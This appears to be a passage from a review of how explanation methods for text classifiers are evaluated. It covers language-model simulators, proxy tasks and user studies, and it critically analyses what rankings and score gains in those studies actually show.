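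The experiment used four datasets: short biographies of people in ten professions, two collections of film reviews, and tweets expressing different emotions. The five classifiers were the transformers DistilBERT and T5, two versions of these retrained to have no negative activations (which matrix factorisation requires), and the language model Llama-3-8B. The simulator was GPT-4o-mini. Combining these with different numbers of concepts, prompts and random seeds gave 24,560 settings according to the main text, but 23,360 according to an appendix. The run cost about 7 dollars.

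Accuracies from different settings are not comparable, since ten professions are harder to predict than two sentiments. *ConSim* therefore treats each setting as a vote, using a method from election theory named after Arthur Copeland. With $a_{s,i}$ for the simulator's accuracy with method i in setting s, and S for the settings that two methods share, the percentage of wins for i over j is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(\mathbb{1}[a_{s,i}>a_{s,j}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[a_{s,i}=a_{s,j}]\right)$$

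A method's rank depends on how many other methods it beats or ties, meaning its $P_{ij}$ against them is at least 50. Matrix factorisation came first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the activations, tied for second. Using single neurons as concepts came fourth. Giving no explanation came fifth, ahead of principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, two standard ways of compressing data into a few directions.

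The ranking was stable across simulators. On a subset of the settings, matrix factorisation ranked first with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the three rankings of the seven options differed only by swaps of neighbouring places. This stability and the low cost are the main arguments for the approach. However, the ranking does not show how large the differences are. A method that beats its rival in 60% of the settings ranks above it whether it wins by one percentage point or by 20.

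*ConSim* also reports that explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt contained the real class names. GPT-4o-mini seemed to classify the texts itself and ignore the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

### High scores from the class names alone

In a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined both conditions more closely. They used six datasets, with one classifier for each, and averaged over many more random selections of texts. They also tested two other kinds of explanation, word attributions from LIME and rationales written by a language model. The simulators were four newer models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

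The ranking was broadly the same. Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of matrix factorisation scored above the no-explanation control, and the two compression methods were again near the bottom. But with the real class names in the prompt, the gains were small. Concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and rationales did not help significantly with any simulator. With Llama, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

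The simulators hardly needed to know anything about the classifier. When the prompt contained only the task, the class names and the text to classify, with no examples and no explanations, scores on several datasets were above 0.7. To see what this means, let a be the share of correctly classified texts on which the simulator agrees with the classifier, and b the share of misclassified texts on which it agrees. Each group makes up half of the test, so

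$$\text{score}=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad b=2\cdot 0.7-a\ \ge\ 1.4-1=0.4$$

Even a simulator that matched the classifier on every correctly classified text would have to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 0.7. If it matched on only 90% of those texts, it would have to reproduce half of the errors.

A simulator that always gave the true class would score only 0.5, so accuracy on the task alone does not explain scores above 0.7. The simulator must often make the same mistakes as a classifier it has no information about. Many of the misclassified texts are probably ambiguous or have questionable labels, so different models tend to give the same "wrong" answer. Random phrases from misclassified abstracts had a similar effect on people in the guessing task.

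The pattern was the opposite for IMDB film reviews. With or without explanations, the simulators' answers almost always matched the true sentiment, so they missed the classifier's errors and agreed with it only 45% to 53% of the time.

Other results also suggest that the answers depended little on the explanations. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer in about 85% of cases. Any two prompts led to the same answer in 77% to 90% of cases, averaged over all four simulators, even when one prompt contained explanations and the other only the class names. The quality of the concepts made little difference either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while singular value decomposition listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the dentist class. Both methods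 averaged 0.712 on these biographies.

Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that the simulator answers mostly from its own knowledge of the task, and that explanations change its answers only slightly. This fits their finding that explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral". Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it would otherwise disagree, did not solve the problem and generally lowered the scores.

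The hypothesis is plausible but unproven, because gains would also be small if the explanations contained little useful information. A planted shortcut could distinguish these cases. If a classifier labels every review with a certain artificial word as negative, and the explanation states this, a simulator that uses the explanation should start to predict "negative" for glowing reviews that contain the word. If it still predicts "positive", it has not used the useful information it was given.

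### Explanations that reveal the hidden class

Replacing the class names with neutral labels should prevent the simulator from classifying the texts directly. But the simulator then has to work out what "Class_0" means, and an explanation can reveal this. To test this, Poché and colleagues constructed a deliberately empty explanation in which the concepts are the classes. If the classifier predicts "surgeon", the explanation is that the concept "surgeon" was present.

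With real class names in the prompt, this explanation, a simple key to the labels, changed the average score by only 0.002 compared with no explanation, as it should. With neutral labels, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and beat every real concept method. The best of those methods, the sparse autoencoder, scored 0.022 lower than the key, or about 0.116 higher than no explanation.

Some of that improvement probably also came from revealing the labels. In an example prompt from *ConSim*, the five words for one concept are "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", and those for another include "nurses" and "nurse". Both "attorney" and "nurse" are classes in that dataset. If the explanation shows that the first concept supports Class_6, the simulator can infer that Class_6 means attorneys and then classify the biographies itself. Deleting the class names from the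 explanations would not prevent this, because "lawyer" or "counsel" also identifies the class.

The words may still be a faithful explanation. A classifier of professions may well respond to "attorney", and users would want to know that. But the score cannot separate this from the word's usefulness in decoding the label. Methods score well when their concepts correspond closely to classes, and gain little from finding, for example, that the classifier labels biographies mentioning Paris as those of photographers.

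### Explanations of answers to questions

The studies above mostly tested explanations as lists of words or concepts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several formats, but for question answering rather than classification. A language model answered 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received the first question and the model's answer to it, and predicted the model's answer to the second, including whether it would decline to answer. It made this prediction once without and once with an explanation of the first answer.

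For some explanations, the researchers turned attributions into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence …". The model generated the others, either as a justification after its answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly matching predictions for three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
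|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most important token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, whole sentences helped considerably, and single tokens hardly helped at all. These gains are much larger than those in the ConSim replication, but they may not measure insight into the model, because the simulator's prompts, as Hong and Roth print them, do not include the passage. An explanation that quotes a sentence therefore also supplies facts that may answer the second question. In one case, the simulator first guessed a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The step-by-step reasoning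 included the fact that the passage only discusses an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator used this fact about the passage to predict correctly that the model would not answer.

As a control for Llama-3, Hong and Roth quoted a random sentence from the passage instead of the one with the highest attribution. The random sentence gave an average gain of 4.5 points, against 16.9 for the highest-attribution sentence. For single tokens, random and real selections were about equally useless. The control shows that the choice of sentence matters. But a sentence that contains the answer to the first question may be more informative about the second than a random one, regardless of what the model relied on. A stricter control would use a simple text search to find the sentence that contains the first answer, and quote that.

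In another experiment in the paper, Hong and Roth trained a small student model to imitate each larger model, with or without explanations as additional training material. The student always had the passage. Training on the most important sentences changed its exact matches by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. This is what one would expect if the earlier gain came from quoting the passage, but it does not prove it, because learning from training material differs from reading an explanation in a prompt.

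The gains also depended heavily on wording and on the simulator. Naming the most important token after the quoted sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama-3, although it removed no information. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulator, the gain from the same sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still gave a gain of 17.9 points.

To find out how much of that reasoning is specific to the model, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. This raised exact matches by 19.6 points, averaged over the six combinations of different models, compared with 21.5 points when the simulator had the model's own reasoning, averaged over the three models. For each model, its own reasoning helped most, so some of the information seems to be specific to the model, but it accounts for only about 2 points of the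 gain.

### What an automated simulator can establish

Automated simulators are useful for comparing many methods under many conditions, and for detecting differences of one or two points that a study with people would miss. However, their consistent rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because several language models may recognise professions from biographies and decode neutral labels in the same way, and the ranking they agree on would partly reflect these abilities. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which conclusions from language models tended to correlate with those from people, but acknowledges that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. Language models may also favour long lists of concepts that a person could not use, because they can refer back to everything in the prompt, while people have to remember the explanations.

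Poché and colleagues recommend reporting each simulator's results separately, preferring more capable simulators, and using enough random selections to give stable estimates with effect sizes. Their own simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Results with larger simulators are hard to predict, because these may follow explanations better but will also solve the task more easily without them. The researchers therefore also recommend new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from prior knowledge.

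Another of their recommendations is to include more of the classifier's errors. If errors make up a share e of the test, the score is

$$(1-e)\,a+e\,b$$

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.45, a simulator that ignores the explanations scores 0.70 when half of the predictions are errors and 0.55 when 80% are. The lower score leaves more room for explanations to show an effect. With two classes, however, a simulator may notice from the examples that the classifier is usually wrong and give the opposite of its own label. If its own labels were all correct, it would score 0.8 when 80% of the predictions are errors, without understanding anything else about the classifier. A test with many errors therefore needs a control in which simulators see the same examples without explanations.

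Poché and colleagues also want every test that hides the class names to include an explanation that reveals only those names. Hong and Roth swap reasoning between models, which suggests a further control for classification, in which the simulator predicts the first classifier's answers using explanations of a second classifier trained for the same task. Only the part of the gain that disappears with this swap is evidence that the simulator has learned something specific to the first classifier.

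## Whether results on test tasks carry over to real use

Researchers test explanation methods on tasks that people rarely do outside an experiment, such as guessing a review's class from three words. They assume that a method that ranks high on these tasks will also rank high when moderators, developers or rejected loan applicants use its explanations. Ultimately, they want explanations that help users achieve a goal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this quality utility and treats it as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

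One can test the assumption directly. Take m explanation methods and one classifier, randomly assign people to the proxy task or the real one, and give both groups the same explanations. If $d_i$ is the difference between method i's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation ρ near 1 supports using the test task as a proxy for real use. With two methods, ρ can only be 1 or −1, and two unrelated rankings agree half the time, so a convincing test needs more methods.

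Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested the same nine methods on all three tasks, which allows a rough check of whether results carry over, because the task on uncertain predictions comes closest to a real decision. The rank correlation between the methods' overall scores on that task and on the guessing task is 0.37 for reviews and 0.20 for abstracts. With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so there may be no relation at all. There could also be a fairly strong one, because the scores for uncertain predictions differed so little that chance probably determined much of the ranking.

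### Predicting an AI's answer and making one's own decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people the same two kinds of explanation in a proxy task and in an actual decision task. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, each with a question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI got 18 plates right and 6 wrong. Its inductive explanations showed four other plates that it treated as similar, while its deductive explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw one kind for 12 plates and the other kind for the other 12.

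In the proxy task, participants also saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the actual task, participants judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's recommendation on the screen. After excluding people who failed simple control questions, the researchers had 183 participants for the proxy task and 102 for the actual one. In the actual task, 65 participants saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

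| Measure | Proxy, examples | Proxy, ingredients | Actual, examples | Actual, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI (%) | 62 | 38 | 37 | 63 |
| Right answers when the AI erred (%) | 40 | 41 | 63 | 48 |

People who had to predict the AI's answers (the proxy task) trusted and preferred the examples, while people who had to decide for themselves (the actual task) trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Accuracy in the proxy task was 64% with either kind of explanation. Overall accuracy in the actual task did not differ significantly either, but people corrected more of the AI's errors when they saw examples. Measuring only proxy accuracy would have missed this advantage. Preferences in the proxy task were consistent with it, but preferences in the actual task were not. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained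 the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone making a decision can simply accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the examples, and the researchers suspect that people in the actual task avoided this effort by relying on the AI. In a further study, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. This is only weak support, because the group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students.

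Accuracy on the proxy task is also hard to interpret because participants knew the true fat content. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer would have scored 75%, well above the actual 64%. By this standard, the explanations apparently didn't help people predict the AI's answers. But they may have helped people decide in the actual task, where people with explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for people with recommendations alone and 46% for people without AI. The 6-point gain over recommendations alone is uncertain, because the significance test seems to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. People with explanations also did no better than the AI would have done alone.

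The experiment did not involve a text classifier. The AI was simulated and the researchers designed its explanations, so the results do not show how well explanations from LIME or LRP would work. An ingredient list is somewhat like a list of highlighted words, and the similar plates resemble the training examples that some methods show. But a person can compare five photographs at a glance and would need minutes to compare five reviews, so examples might lose their advantage with text because people might not read them. The experiment is a good counterexample to the general claim that proxy results carry over to real use, but it gives no estimate of how often they fail to carry over for text.

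### How often researchers have checked

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies of explanations from five years of major conferences. It lists 25 papers under objective understanding, which researchers measure with proxy tasks such as predicting a model's output, and 20 under the joint performance of people and AI. Only five papers are on both lists, including the one by Buçinca and colleagues, and a study can measure both without checking whether one predicts the other. Rong and colleagues warn that slight differences between a proxy task and its application may invalidate the findings, but they cite only the food experiment as evidence.

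Most research on explanations doesn't include even a proxy task with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. Rong and colleagues cite a much higher share, about 20%, but only of projects that evaluate explanations, whereas Suh and colleagues counted every paper with the relevant keywords. Suh and colleagues may have missed a few human studies because they looked for them only in the 253 papers that contained terms suggesting human involvement.

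### From automatic scores to human understanding

For a method that does well on sufficiency or planted words to be useful in practice, its score has to carry over to what people understand, and their understanding has to carry over to what they do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an experiment with 200 participants. They generated curves in which a short stretch contained either a peak or a valley, and this alone determined the class that a supposed AI assigned. Random fluctuations of similar size hid the stretch. A heatmap marked all of it for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's class for 20 new curves, each with a heatmap, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

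| Overlap with the true stretch (%) | Right predictions (%) | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

More accurate explanations helped, but not at every step. People did no better with 70% overlap than with 55%, and the results ruled out a true difference of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Improving a method's automatic score may therefore have no effect on users, either because the explanations are still too inaccurate or because people can't work out the rule from them.

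Baer and colleagues used abstract curves so that participants could not draw on prior knowledge. Readers of text nearly always have such knowledge, which may make the relation between automatic scores and results with people even less clear. The earlier studies that Baer and colleagues review tested real explanation methods on images and found little agreement between scores and results. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between automatic scores and how well people predicted a classifier's output. Kares and colleagues found that automatic scores, proxy tasks and people's ratings did not all rank the same method best out of three.

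Two fairly strong links would still not make a strong chain. Let $r_{ap}$ be the correlation between automatic and proxy scores across methods, and $r_{pu}$ the correlation between proxy scores and performance in use. The correlation between automatic scores and use then satisfies

$$r_{au}\ \ge\ r_{ap}\,r_{pu}-\sqrt{(1-r_{ap}^2)(1-r_{pu}^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.7, the lower bound on the correlation between automatic scores and usefulness is −0.02. Automatic scores could then be unrelated to usefulness even though each of the two correlations is fairly strong.

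### Checking a verdict against the evidence

Fact-checking is closer to real work with text. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowd workers assess eight claims taken from professional fact-checking sites. A 14-billion-parameter language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

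One group saw an explanation that justified the verdict with passages from the documents. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, showing where passages agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used (%) | Wrong verdicts used (%) | Difference (points) | Opened all documents (%) |
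|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 36.6 | 57 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 39.3 | 55 |
| None | 72.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 83 |

The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. Participants said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and on the explanation in 51.8%. Those without an explanation were much more likely to open every document. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. This could benefit a busy fact-checker, but tasks in which people guess or predict a classifier's output would not reveal it.

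Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether the claim was true or false and set no time limit. In three trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and its explanation, since the documents were enough to answer the question. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and allowed five minutes per claim. They had to make the task less natural to study the explanations, because in the original version a perfect explanation and a random one might well have led to the same decisions.

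The final task still differs considerably from newsroom work. Participants were not professional fact-checkers, they could not see the names of the sources, which many of them wanted, and they could choose "do more research" without penalty. The results on trust are also doubtful. Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43), but also that the correlation was negative in each of the three groups. These results cannot both be true, given that the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they used the verdicts.

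### What a simple test can rule out

The fact-checking study illustrates why researchers keep using proxy tasks. Its participants had a verdict, its certainty, an explanation, two documents and their own knowledge, so when an explanation didn't help, it is hard to tell whether it was ineffective or simply not needed. In a proxy task where people see only the selected words, their answers can depend only on those words and on what they already know. Baer and colleagues could set the accuracy of their explanations to exact levels because their task was artificial. Schlegel and colleagues note that every new method requires another expensive round of experiments with people, whereas an automatic measure can be rerun at once.

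Cost is a weaker argument for proxy tasks when lay people can do the real task. Buçinca and colleagues paid 2 dollars per person for the proxy task and 5 for the actual one, and Warren and colleagues paid participants about £940 in total. Finding enough specialists is the bigger problem. Rong and colleagues cite a review in which most studies of experts had only five to ten participants, far too few to rank nine explanation methods. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose replacing people with language models that also process images in tests designed around a purpose, such as improving a model. They tried this with 14 models and five purposes, and present it as a complement to user testing. It makes such tests cheaper to repeat, but researchers must also show that the language models respond to explanations as people do.

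A proxy task may be more useful for rejecting methods than for choosing among good ones. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement: explanations that don't support it under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Similarly, if a method's words tell people no more than random words do, its developer should have to show that it helps anyone. How heavy this burden is depends on how often useful methods fail the test:

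$$\frac{P(\text{useful}\mid\text{fails})}{P(\text{useless}\mid\text{fails})}=\frac{P(\text{useful})}{P(\text{useless})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{useful})}{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{useless})}$$

Suppose that 30% of explanation methods are useful in practice and that 90% of the useless ones fail the test. If 20% of the useful ones also fail, a method that fails has about a 9% chance of being useful. If 70% of the useful ones fail, that chance is 25%, slightly below the 30% before the test.

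Useful methods will often fail an insensitive test. When people compared two review classifiers in the 2019 study, no method was significantly better than the random baselines, so failing that task is very weak evidence against any one method. In the guessing task, several methods beat random words by more than 0.5, so a failure there is stronger evidence. A test should therefore include at least one explanation that ought to succeed, such as words known to have determined the prediction, to show that success is possible.

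A useful method can also score badly because the test measures something its users don't need. The name "Clint" doesn't help a reader guess the class of a film review, but a developer looking for accidental patterns in the training data would want to see it. LRP scored lower in the guessing task because its evidence for wrong predictions was unconvincing, but someone deciding whether to accept a prediction can take such evidence as a warning.

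*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people classified texts with an AI's help, one on deceptive hotel reviews and one on the sentiment of book and beer reviews. Most of the potential benefit of explanations came from helping people use information in the text, which could raise accuracy by roughly 10% in one task and 15% in the other over seeing only the AI's prediction. An explanation can provide this benefit by drawing attention to a telling phrase, even if the reader learns nothing about the classifier, so a test of how well people predict the classifier's output would not measure it.

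If an explanation method fails a test task, we can infer that it will also fail in real use, provided that the test can detect a good explanation and the use depends on the ability being tested. For example, an explanation that identifies the influential words no better than chance can hardly help someone edit a text to change its classification.

Researchers could check whether a proxy ranking carries over to real use with moderate effort, by testing a few methods from the top and bottom of the ranking, along with random words, on the real task. If the bottom methods help users as much as the top ones, the proxy task is not measuring what these users need. Including the bottom methods is essential because testing only the top ones could not show that the proxy task had ranked a useful method too low.
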